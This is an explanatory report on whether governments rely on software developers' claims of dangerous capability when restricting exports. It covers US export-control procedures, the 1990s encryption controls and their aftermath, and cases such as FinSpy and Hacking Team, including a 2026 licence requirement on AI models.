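# Do governments accept developers' claims of dangerous capability when they restrict software exports?

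## How does a government restrict the export of software, and on what grounds?

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign place or person. Governments control exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Dual-use items include machine tools, sensors, computer chips and a good deal of software. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers controls on dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations.

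Software is difficult for officials to assess because the people who know best what a program can do are often its developers, who have a financial interest in the answer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, a US company that had itself warned about what such models could do. By then, governments had been deciding for about thirty years whether to rely on the word of a software developer, a rival, or their own agencies.

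### A program sold abroad

Suppose a company in Texas writes a program that lays out the circuits of computer chips and sends a copy over the internet to a customer in Japan. This is an export, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". If the customer passes the copy to a firm in Vietnam, that is a re-export, and the US rules still apply because the program came from the United States. If the company shows the program's source code (the text that programmers write) to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, called a deemed export, even though nothing has left Texas. The deemed export rule covers source code and technical knowledge but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

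Whether the company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the use. The company first checks the control list, the official list of items that need a licence, each defined by its technical features. An item that falls under the regulations but is not on the list is classified as EAR99, and can usually be exported without a licence unless the customer, country or use is restricted. Most published software is not covered by the regulations, though encryption code has its own conditions.

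Cadence Design Systems, a US company, sold chip-design software to a Chinese customer that was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which was on BIS's list of restricted organisations. Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The case depended on who the customer was and what Cadence had reason to know about it, and the government did not have to show that the software was unusually dangerous.

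In all these examples, someone receives a copy or some knowledge. A customer who runs a program on the developer's servers receives neither. Whether this kind of use counts as an export is part of the dispute over the legal basis of the June 2026 restriction.

### A letter to one company

BIS can require one company to get a licence for a named item without waiting for a change to the control list or issuing a general rule. It does this by sending the company an is-informed letter. According to BIS guidance (2024), each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, the policy BIS will follow in reviewing applications, and how to apply. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach.

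BIS can issue the letters quickly, and they can require a licence for items that needed none the day before. In 2022 it sent some to chip companies before issuing its general rule on chips for China that October. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the items in such letters were not on the control list and that companies were not getting equal treatment. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) reports that letters in May 2025 covered chip-design software, among other goods bound for China.

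The legal threshold for a letter can be low. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS may impose a licence requirement because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS then reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The provision does not specify how BIS must establish the risk, and it gives the company no hearing before the letter arrives. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department cited two grounds to Anthropic: this provision and the 2018 Act's section on new technologies.

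### The official tests for listing an item

Listing is slower and has published criteria. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states including the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, keeps a common list of dual-use items, which its members put into national law at their own pace. The criteria, first adopted in 1994, appear in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018). To qualify at all, an item must be a "major or key" element in the development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Members then consider four further points:

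- Foreign availability. If buyers can get the same thing outside the member states, a control achieves little.
- Whether states can control the export effectively. This is hard for anything that a buyer can copy and send in seconds.
- Whether they can specify the item clearly and objectively. "Designs transistors of such-and-such a structure" would pass; "dangerous in the wrong hands" would not.
- Whether another international regime already controls it, in which case Wassenaar normally leaves it alone.

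In section 1758 of the 2018 Act, the US Congress added a separate process for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies". Several agencies identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". They must consider how the technology is developing in foreign countries, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a period for public comment. The Commerce Secretary can then control the technology by regulation, or in the interim by informing a person that a licence is required, the same wording used in is-informed letters.

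The American factors and the Wassenaar criteria both cover foreign supply and whether a control would work. The American factors also include harm to domestic innovation, but unlike the Wassenaar criteria, they do not require an objective specification. This omission matters for a technology whose dangerous features nobody can yet measure.

Neither text gives formal weight to a developer's own warning. The Act names four sources of information: public material, classified material (including information from the Director of National Intelligence), reviews of foreign investments, and the advice of BIS's technical committees. A developer's warning could reach officials as public material or through a committee, and because the list is not exhaustive, officials may also listen to a developer in private. But they do not have to seek the developer's view or rank it above anyone else's. When a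 company applies for a licence to export one of these technologies, however, the Secretary must take into account information from the Director of National Intelligence about the threat.

Under Wassenaar, exporters must notify the authorities in only one situation, which is set out in a 2003 understanding on unlisted items. If an exporter knows that a buyer in a country under an arms embargo intends a military use, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Because the duty concerns the buyer's plans, it does not extend to a developer who finds that its own program has a dangerous capability.

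### Where the developer's word comes in

Developers have the most influence over classification, the decision about which entry on the control list, if any, describes a product. Usually the exporter classifies the product alone, comparing the entries with its specifications as BIS's *Commodity Jurisdiction* describes. It can also ask BIS for a ruling. Under BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the applicant must attach technical specifications, brochures or papers, and must recommend a classification or explain why it cannot. BIS therefore starts from the developer's description of its own product, but makes the decision itself. For encryption products, a coordinator at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, also reviews the requests and the self-classification reports. This arrangement grew out of the encryption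 controls of the 1990s.

In these procedures a developer normally has reason to argue that its product needs less control. For example, in January 2025 BIS put certain AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on the control list. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model was too modest to be covered, because training it had taken fewer computing operations than it would take to match the best published model on standard benchmarks. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

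The advisory committees give industry a say in what the list should contain. They bring company representatives and officials together to discuss technical parameters, according to BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*. In November 2026, BIS listed two committees and no upcoming meetings. The committee on new technologies has up to 50 members, who need a high security clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Under BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), it "functions solely as an advisory body", and its members from outside government serve in a representative capacity, so officials should treat their advice as coming from interested parties. Companies without a seat can still speak at an open session or, according to a BIS notice (2026) for the June 2026 meeting, submit confidential business information for the closed one.

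The value of this consultation depends on the officials in charge. One committee's public session in September 2025 lasted 36 seconds, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). Matthew Borman, a former senior BIS official, told the publication that apart from public comments on rules there was "no other set mechanism for that kind of dialogue". But BIS can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and collect comments afterwards. It did this with the November 2026 rule, which had a 60-day comment period. BIS sends is-informed letters directly to their recipients without publishing a draft for comment.

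Companies can also brief officials privately, with no set procedure and often no public record. This channel may matter most. Citing press reports, Mayer Brown traces the Anthropic letter to another US company's approach to senior officials. Mayer Brown also describes a different AI developer that previewed its models to the government before launch and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners.

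### Four kinds of claim

A developer may make quite different statements to officials through any of these channels, and its commercial interest gives it reason to make some of them and avoid others.

| Claim | What the developer states | Usual pull of commercial interest | Official test it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | The software can do something dangerous | Mixed: towards silence if a licence would cost sales, towards exaggeration if danger advertises power | Military capability (Wassenaar); "essential to the national security" (US Act) |
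| Safeguard claim | Protections keep the dangerous capability from being misused | Towards overstatement | None named in either text |
| Availability claim | Equivalent software exists elsewhere, so a control would achieve little | Towards overstatement | Foreign availability (Wassenaar); development abroad and effectiveness (US Act) |
| Cost claim | A control would damage the developer, its industry or its customers | Towards overstatement | Effect on development at home (US Act) |

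A developer may benefit from claiming that its AI model is dangerous, so such a claim is not necessarily an admission against interest. A company selling a chip-design program gains nothing by calling it a weapon, but a company selling a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, may gain a good deal, because the ability to find flaws in other people's software is also what its customers want to buy. The company might also welcome rules that burden its competitors more.

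A rival company loses little, and may profit, if officials conclude that another company's safeguards have failed. It may also be right, and may have the skill to find a fault that officials would miss. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, writes more generally in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that companies may have technical expertise that governments lack, along with commercial incentives that do not necessarily match public objectives.

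Distinguishing capability claims from safeguard claims matters most when a developer makes both at once, for example by saying that its model is dangerous but that its protections contain the danger. A government can accept the first claim and reject the second in the same decision.

### Four questions for every case

Cases from different decades are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each: who first called the software dangerous, what the developer said, what the government checked for itself, and what it then did. The third question is usually the hardest to answer, because BIS keeps information from licence applications confidential unless a senior official approves its release, the emerging-technology committee is exempt from the usual disclosure rules for advisory bodies, and intelligence assessments are classified. A lack of published testing is therefore weak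 evidence that no testing took place.

When a government restricts software exports after a developer warns of a dangerous capability, the order of events does not establish that the warning caused the restriction. Officials may have learned of the same capability from their own agencies and would then have imposed the restriction anyway. They may have acted on a later report from someone else, or on a different claim, as when a developer warns about what its model can do but the government moves only after a third party reports that the safeguards have failed. The government may also have had another motive. Miller & Chevalier observe that in 2025 and early 2026 the United States increasingly used export controls as an instrument of foreign policy, and the chip-design letters of May 2025 went out while the administration was looking for goods of strategic importance to China.

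Better evidence would be a government test completed before the decision, or a stated reason that matches only the developer's claim. It would also help to know how officials treated similar software whose developer gave no warning. If they restricted that software too, the first developer's warning probably made little difference.

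## Whom did the US government believe about encryption in the 1990s?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Key length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try.

In the 1990s, the claim that encryption was dangerous came from the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, rather than from the American companies that wanted to export it. The NSA expected to lose intelligence if its targets could buy good encryption off the shelf, and the FBI expected to lose the use of wiretaps. The companies answered that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere and that the controls were giving the market to non-American firms.

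Neither side doubted that strong encryption worked. Walker (1993), a former Defense Department official who ran the company Trusted Information Systems, told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Software Publishers Association that the government's ability to decrypt its adversaries' messages would keep shrinking whatever it did. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), senior intelligence officials took much the same view of the long run. They wanted export controls to slow this decline. The controls also let the government examine new products closely, because exporters had to submit them for approval.

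The FBI's problem was encryption use within the United States, where Americans could legally buy any encryption they liked. Export rules helped there too, because many companies preferred to make one version of a product for all customers, with encryption weak enough to export. Netscape offered a browser with weak encryption for download and sold a stronger version in shops, but far more Americans used the download. The FBI told the committee that the controls had probably slowed the spread of encryption among American buyers as well.

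### What 40 bits and 56 bits meant

Much of the argument was about key length. Exporters could easily get approval for 40-bit keys, but they wanted to sell the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys. The US government had published DES in 1977, and banks and companies around the world had adopted it.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed how weak even DES had become by building a machine for less than $250,000 that could find a DES key in days. It tried about 90 billion keys a second and found the key in 56 hours, after covering about a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed, trying all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys takes about 12 seconds. DES uses 56-bit keys, of which there are 65,536 times as many, so trying them all takes about nine days.

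| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possible keys. The machine could attack only DES, so the other rows apply its speed to other ciphers hypothetically.

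Breaking 40-bit encryption did not require special hardware. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, decrypted a message sent through the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

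### The munitions list and the 40-bit arrangement

US law had long treated encryption as a weapon. Until 1983 the State Department required an individual licence for every export of a cryptographic product, under the same munitions list that covered arms. The department could take as long as it wanted, refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and ignore whether similar products were available abroad. No court could review its licensing decisions. The NSA advised the department on the risk to national security.

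The government loosened its encryption export rules in steps. It put products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering on the Commerce Department's control list, which made them easier to export. It also let banks use encryption of any strength for money transactions, because national security officials accepted that the world's financial system needed protection.

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association won a faster route for mass-market software. A product could move to the Commerce list if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with 40-bit keys. The arrangement also set a 512-bit limit on the public-key numbers that two computers use to agree on a secret key. This limit was also low, because public-key systems need much longer numbers than ordinary ciphers for the same strength.

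Officials tested whether a product met these terms rather than taking the vendor's word for it. The State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key, the vendor encrypted the data with its product, and the department compared the result with the correct answer. This check was easy and objective, but it only established that the vendor had implemented the approved cipher properly, not whether 40 bits was the right limit.

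The National Research Council committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit on key length and found none. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise among all the parties. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter and could change them without a formal public comment period. Many people outside government assumed that the NSA would approve only what it could easily break. The committee pointed out that, by this reasoning, no export standard the NSA agreed to could ever satisfy a customer.

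Customers did seem to reason that way. Walker's company made a 40-bit version of its secure e-mail program and got the quick approval, but by October 1993 it had found no buyer at home or abroad.

### Zimmermann, Clipper and Lotus Notes

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail with 128-bit keys. He warned users not to take it out of the country. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where anyone in the world could copy it, and by 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for possible breaches of the export laws. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then PGP was among the most widely used systems for secure e-mail on the internet.

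The National Research Council committee tried to work out what had worried the agencies. It wrote that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat, but that 20 million copies might. The export rules did not mention the number of users, so officials had to rely on the broad wording that covered any cryptographic software. On this reading, the danger depended on how many people adopted a program, which its author could not foresee or control.

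In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA had designed for telephones and similar devices. Its 80-bit key made it far stronger than DES. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Giving a third party a copy of the key in this way is called key escrow, or key recovery in later versions of the policy. Use of the chip was voluntary.

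The government developed Clipper itself and asked buyers to trust its claim about the chip's safeguards. The cipher was secret, so buyers could not examine it, and foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow feature. Walker (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that many Americans shared his concerns about the plan. Few people bought the devices.

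In August 1995 the administration proposed a form of key escrow that didn't need special hardware. It offered to relax export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that approved agents held copies of the keys.

Lotus, the maker of the office program Notes, reached its own settlement in January 1996. The export edition of Notes used 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could read them and attached the result to each message. The 1998 machine would have taken 12 seconds to search the 40 bits left for the NSA, and six and a half years to search the 64 bits that anyone else faced. The government accepted Lotus's argument that foreign customers needed protection from thieves and competitors, but kept its own access. Some foreign customers did not understand the terms. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper caused some alarm in Sweden by reporting that the country's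 members of parliament and tax officials were using the program.

### Counting foreign products

The developers' best evidence was a survey that the Software Publishers Association commissioned in May 1993. It tested the administration's claim that controls cost American firms nothing because no comparable foreign products existed. The researchers gathered product literature, trade articles and replies to requests on the internet. At least two people checked each brochure, and the team tried to telephone the vendor when a technical description was unclear. The survey left out voice and fax products.

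By October they had found 264 foreign encryption products from 21 countries, of which 123 used DES. Britain accounted for 86. They also counted 142 American products with DES that companies could export only in very limited circumstances.

Walker's team then ordered file-encryption programs from firms in Israel, Britain, Denmark, Germany and Russia, and all of them arrived within days. Walker judged them first-rate and put several on the table in front of the subcommittee.

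Officials from Commerce and the NSA met the researchers in July 1993 and, according to Walker, seemed satisfied with the method. Four weeks later a government representative said that it was not enough that foreign products existed, and that somebody needed to assess their effect on the market. Walker complained that in similar cases the Commerce Department asked only whether foreign products existed. He suspected that the administration would ask for more information however much the industry collected.

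The government's reply had some merit, though. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from people the NSA wanted to listen to, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their word processor or e-mail program. The National Research Council committee found that very few foreign vendors built encryption into such general software. Stand-alone security programs were less convenient, so fewer people used them and they were less of a threat to intelligence gathering.

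The committee also doubted the products' quality. By 1996 the survey covered more than 800 products, but the researchers had obtained fewer than 10% of them. Committee members found serious faults even in the brochures and manuals, which presumably showed the products at their best. One British program accepted a one-character key, and the manual for another foreign product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". But the committee saw no reason to think American stand-alone products were better on average. It cited a magazine reviewer, untrained in cryptography, who had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

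In a later edition of the survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. They found that at least 167 of these used ciphers stronger than DES, and they considered foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and most of the new information came from company web pages. The count is therefore good evidence that foreign firms were selling encryption, but weaker evidence of how well it worked or who used it.

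### What the lost sales were worth

The industry's cost claims were harder to check. Walker had anecdotes, mostly without company names. In one, a firm lost a $400,000 order from a foreign government that had chosen its product as a security standard. In another, a large computer company lost two sales in Western Europe, worth about $80 million together, because the customers wanted a whole system and its encryption could not be exported.

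Estimates of the controls' cost to the whole industry varied enormously. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million. That year Ray Ozzie, whose company developed Lotus Notes, testified for the Business Software Alliance that $6 billion to $9 billion of American revenue was at risk. In December 1995 the Computer Systems Policy Project, another industry group, forecast that by 2000 the controls would put at risk $3 billion to $6 billion a year in encryption sales, plus $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of the accompanying computer systems.

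These figures measure different things. A known loss is an order that went elsewhere, while revenue at risk includes every product a customer might refuse because of its encryption. Even a lost order is ambiguous. If a foreign firm wins a contract that required strong encryption, the customer may also have preferred the firm's price. An American company that nobody invites to bid may never hear of the contract.

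The National Research Council committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It accepted a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year, which it called significant but not large enough to settle the policy question, and expected the amount to grow. Nobody could properly test the forecast for 2000 because the government lifted most of the controls that January.

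### The government's own study

The administration conducted its own investigation. In late 1994 the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, ordered a study of the world market for encryption software and how export controls were affecting American companies. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) and the NSA finished the study in July 1995 and released a declassified version in January 1996. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, described its method to a Senate committee (Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*).

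Commercial staff at 31 US embassies reported on local demand and the American share of the market. The NSA's codebreakers examined 28 foreign products. The bureau also sent a questionnaire to about 200 firms it believed were in the encryption business, and 36 replied.

The results supported each side in part. American companies dominated the general software market, where the controls had so far had a minimal effect. Makers of specialised security products did worse, because many could not sell abroad at all. In about half the countries, local sources thought the controls had reduced the American market share. Foreign products that advertised DES were hurting American firms whether or not the advertising was accurate, because buyers could not tell. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996) emphasised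 that some foreign products did not provide the protection they advertised.

Outsiders could not check that last finding. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a critical paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that the government had blacked out the analysis of foreign products in the public copies. A more basic weakness was that the NSA, the main source of the claim that exports were dangerous, also judged whether foreign products were good enough to make the controls pointless. It probably had the best codebreakers in the world, but it was not neutral.

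Reinsch called the response to the questionnaire disappointing and concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to quantify the harm. Testimony to the National Research Council suggests that fear may also have kept companies from responding. Several firms would speak to its committee only in confidence because they feared that open criticism might damage their next licence application. Officials could easily have mistaken the lack of complaints for satisfaction with the export controls.

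Official licensing figures had a similar flaw. The NSA told the committee that the government approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Vendors replied that they negotiated with the NSA long before applying and never submitted products that officials indicated would fail. Both accounts could be true, because the statistics began with the formal application and so left out the earlier negotiations and the products vendors never submitted.

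### A committee with security clearances

The National Research Council's study, which the Defense and Commerce departments paid for, was the nearest thing to an independent check. The committee included a former deputy director of the NSA and a former attorney general, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, so it was unlikely to favour industry. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances and could hear the classified case for controls.

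The committee's cleared members concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information, although officials had suggested for years that people who knew the secrets would agree with them. The members wrote that secret material often mattered for particular operations, but that nobody needed it to understand why the policy existed or how it should change. The committee also complained that the government had not fully explained why it rejected some alternatives.

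The National Research Council committee partly believed both sides. It accepted that encryption threatened intelligence gathering and that export controls had slowed the spread of encryption. But it thought widespread use was inevitable, and it worried that the controls would help foreign competitors over whom the US government had less influence. It recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, as long as they gave the government full technical specifications, and that keeping some controls on stronger products would "buy time" for the agencies to adjust.

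### The order of November 1996

Six months later President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list, as the industry had wanted for years. In the accompanying memorandum, Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cited the importance of the encryption market to the US economy, so to that extent the government had taken the cost claims into account.

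Claims about foreign availability had less influence. The law behind the Commerce list required officials to consider foreign availability, so moving encryption to that list should have given the surveys legal force for the first time. Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), prevented this by exempting encryption from the availability provisions. Clinton justified the exemption by determining that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products "are or appear to be available", and that nobody could examine the facts about foreign availability in public or in court without exposing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products, but did not have to act on what he found.

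The order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote in the review of encryption licences. Both agencies that had claimed encryption was dangerous could now formally influence licensing decisions through the Defense and Justice departments.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out the detailed terms on 30 December. For two years from January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products after a single review if they promised to develop or market products with key recovery. To keep the permission, they had to submit a business plan with milestones and show progress every six months. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with longer keys.

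The committee had recommended allowing exports of 56-bit encryption in return for technical specifications. The administration attached a much bigger condition, using exporters' need for a licence to create a market for key recovery that customers had not created.

### What other countries did

This policy depended on other governments, because if Germany or Britain let its companies sell strong encryption without key recovery, customers could buy it there instead. Reinsch told the Senate that every major producing country controlled encryption exports to some extent, and that France, Russia and Israel also restricted imports or domestic use. Walker had heard similar assurances about Britain and Germany, but his test purchases suggested that exporters there simply filled out a form and shipped the product.

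His company could not export its secure e-mail program even to the British Ministry of Defence, so its London office hired British scientists to write a new version from the published specifications. The company believed it could then import the British version into the United States.

The Wassenaar Arrangement did not remove these differences, because each member applied the common list through its own licensing system. The list's general exemption for mass-market software covered encryption until 1998, but the United States exempted encryption products only if they passed a review. According to *Cryptography and Liberty*, a survey by the international civil-liberties coalition GILC, Argentina joined the arrangement while its justice ministry was distributing the encryption program PGP.

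In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to stop controlling exports of encryption up to 56 bits and to control mass-market products above 64 bits. American negotiators had won a common limit for mass-market software, but the members gave key recovery no special treatment. But in January 1999 France, previously one of the strictest governments on encryption, announced that it would allow unrestricted domestic use of keys up to 128 bits, and in June Germany declared its support for strong encryption without restrictions on its use.

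### Why the government gave way

The United States had already begun to relax its export controls. In July 1998 it announced that it would let companies sell strong encryption without key recovery to financial institutions in 45 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. In September it added insurers, health organisations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. A year later the White House announced that it would open most of the remaining market, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users, except in countries under embargo. They could also export retail products to foreign governments.

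The surveys alone cannot explain this. The industry had shown in 1993 that foreign products existed, and the administration had set that evidence aside by executive order in 1996. The later surveys mostly added more products to the count. By 1998 there was also evidence of lost business, which officials had asked for at the start. Hoffman and colleagues quote an official advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software.

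Internet commerce fits the timing better. Banks, insurers and online shops were the first to get relief from export controls, and they most needed to protect customers' data. In *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who had defended Clipper, argued that electronic commerce demanded a new approach to encryption policy. Internet commerce also strengthened the security case within government for allowing strong encryption, since weak encryption now exposed American businesses to foreign spies and thieves.

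Key recovery failed over the same period, and this probably mattered as much. The 56-bit export permission was a bargain in which companies would build recovery systems and other countries would adopt them. Other countries did not, and the policy became a commercial liability. Hoffman and colleagues quote the advisory committee's finding that foreign governments and local security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The 1998 DES machine then made permission to export 56-bit products much less of a reward.

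Congress and the courts added pressure. In 1996 Reinsch had urged the Senate to reject a bill to lift the controls, but by 1999 more than half the members of the House had cosponsored a similar one. Lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger, who argued that the controls restricted free speech, also threatened the rules on publishing source code. These influences are difficult to separate, and officials may have given different weight to each. A fair guess is that commerce and the collapse of key recovery made a change necessary, while the lobbying and litigation affected its timing.

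The government did not conclude that the NSA and the FBI had been wrong about the danger. When it announced the new policy in September 1999, it also asked Congress for $80 million for an FBI centre to deal with encrypted evidence. Exporters still had to submit products for a technical review, and under the January 2000 rule they still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, which were the NSA's most important targets. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the distinction between government and other buyers for the European Union and eight other countries.

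### Weak ciphers fifteen years later

The 40-bit and 512-bit limits outlasted the policy. In the 1990s engineers built "export-grade" options into the protocol that protects web traffic, so that an American server could communicate with a foreign browser. After 2000 nobody needed these options, but many servers still supported them.

In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption, and the server replied with a 512-bit public key. The browser should have rejected the key because it hadn't requested export-grade encryption, but a bug in several widely used programs, including Apple's and Google's browsers, made them accept it. The attacker could then work out the matching private key in several hours, with about $100 of rented computing, and read or change the traffic.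 Around a third of websites with trusted certificates still offered the weak keys, and the researchers demonstrated the attack using the NSA's public website.

Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described the Logjam attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It used the export-grade version of another method for agreeing on keys and relied on a flaw in the protocol itself. Most of the vulnerable servers shared the same 512-bit number, so after a week of computation on that number, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each. About 8% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

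Software makers share the blame, because they could have removed the old options at any time after 2000. But the options existed only because the government had insisted on weak encryption for foreigners, and in 2015 they exposed Americans as well. None of the official reviews in the 1990s had included this among the policy's harms, although the National Research Council committee warned that weak encryption abroad would endanger American companies that communicated with foreigners.

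Defenders of the controls reply that the aim was to delay the spread of encryption, and that the agencies gained several years. The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American companies dominated the software market and foreign firms had not filled the gap. But it observed that few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal at any strength, so some of the delay would have happened anyway. What the NSA learned from foreign messages in those years, and whether it used the time to prepare for stronger encryption, is still largely secret.

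## When have governments restricted software whose makers did not call it dangerous?

Since 2012 governments have restricted exports of spyware, hacking tools, programs that analyse satellite images, chip-design software and the system that chooses videos for TikTok users. As far as the public record shows, none of the makers had warned officials that its product was dangerous. Human rights groups and security researchers warned about spyware. In the other cases officials judged for themselves what a foreign military might do with the software, or wanted something to bargain with.

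### FinSpy and a rule about encryption

Gamma International, a British company, sold governments a family of spy programs called FinFisher. In a promotional video for one of them, an agent installs a server inside an internet provider's network. The server identifies the target's connection and sends a fake iTunes update, which infects the target's computer with a program called FinSpy and gives the agent full access to it. Some of the products could also switch on a device's microphone and camera.

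On 12 July 2012 lawyers for Privacy International, a London campaign group, described the video in a letter to the British business secretary and asked for immediate export controls. The government's lawyers replied on 8 August that the business secretary had already assessed FinSpy and told Gamma that it needed a licence to export the software anywhere outside the European Union. The High Court of Justice's *Privacy International, R (On the Application Of) v The Commissioner* (2014), a judgment in a later lawsuit, quotes the reason, which was that FinSpy was "designed to use controlled cryptography".

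The program needed a licence because of its encryption, not because it could take over somebody's computer, which the control list did not cover in 2012. A rival product that spied just as well but had weaker encryption might not have needed one. EU sanctions did cover equipment for infecting computers remotely, but only for sales to Syria and Iran.

Gamma itself had asked for the ruling. It sent officials a classification enquiry in June 2012, a month before the letter from the campaigners' lawyers, and got its answer on 2 August. It had never asked before, although FinSpy had been on the market for six years, according to Privacy International. The letter therefore cannot by itself explain the decision, although asking for a classification is not the same as warning that the software is dangerous. Gamma may have asked because of bad publicity, or because a lawyer told it to. The government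 refused to release its discussions with the company, saying Gamma had held them in confidence. The judge heard nothing from Gamma and took no view on the complaints against it.

Officials seem to have checked FinSpy themselves, but they only had to establish whether it used controlled encryption, not whether the government of Egypt or Bahrain would abuse it.

### Italy and Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold a similar program called Remote Control System. Much more is publicly known about its dealings with officials because hackers posted 400 gigabytes of its e-mails and documents online in July 2015.

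Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had found signs of Hacking Team's program in countries including Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, published by Privacy International, recounts that Privacy International sent this evidence to the Italian authorities in March 2014 and asked them to use a "catch-all", a legal provision that lets a government control an unlisted item because of how a buyer may use it. In October the Ministry of Economic Development used the provision to freeze the company's exports. The Intercept (2015) reported that the order cited possible use in "internal repression and violations of human rights" but named no countries and no source, so it is hard to know whether the ministry investigated beyond reading Citizen Lab's reports.

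The company's chief executive, David Vincenzetti, privately estimated that it had enough money for about four months, and the company responded to the order by telling its contacts that it could be destroyed. Some of those contacts were also customers, including the Carabinieri (Italy's military police) and the prime minister's office. Investors, including Milan's regional government, joined the appeal, and senior military officials raised the matter with the ministry. In November the ministry revoked the order.

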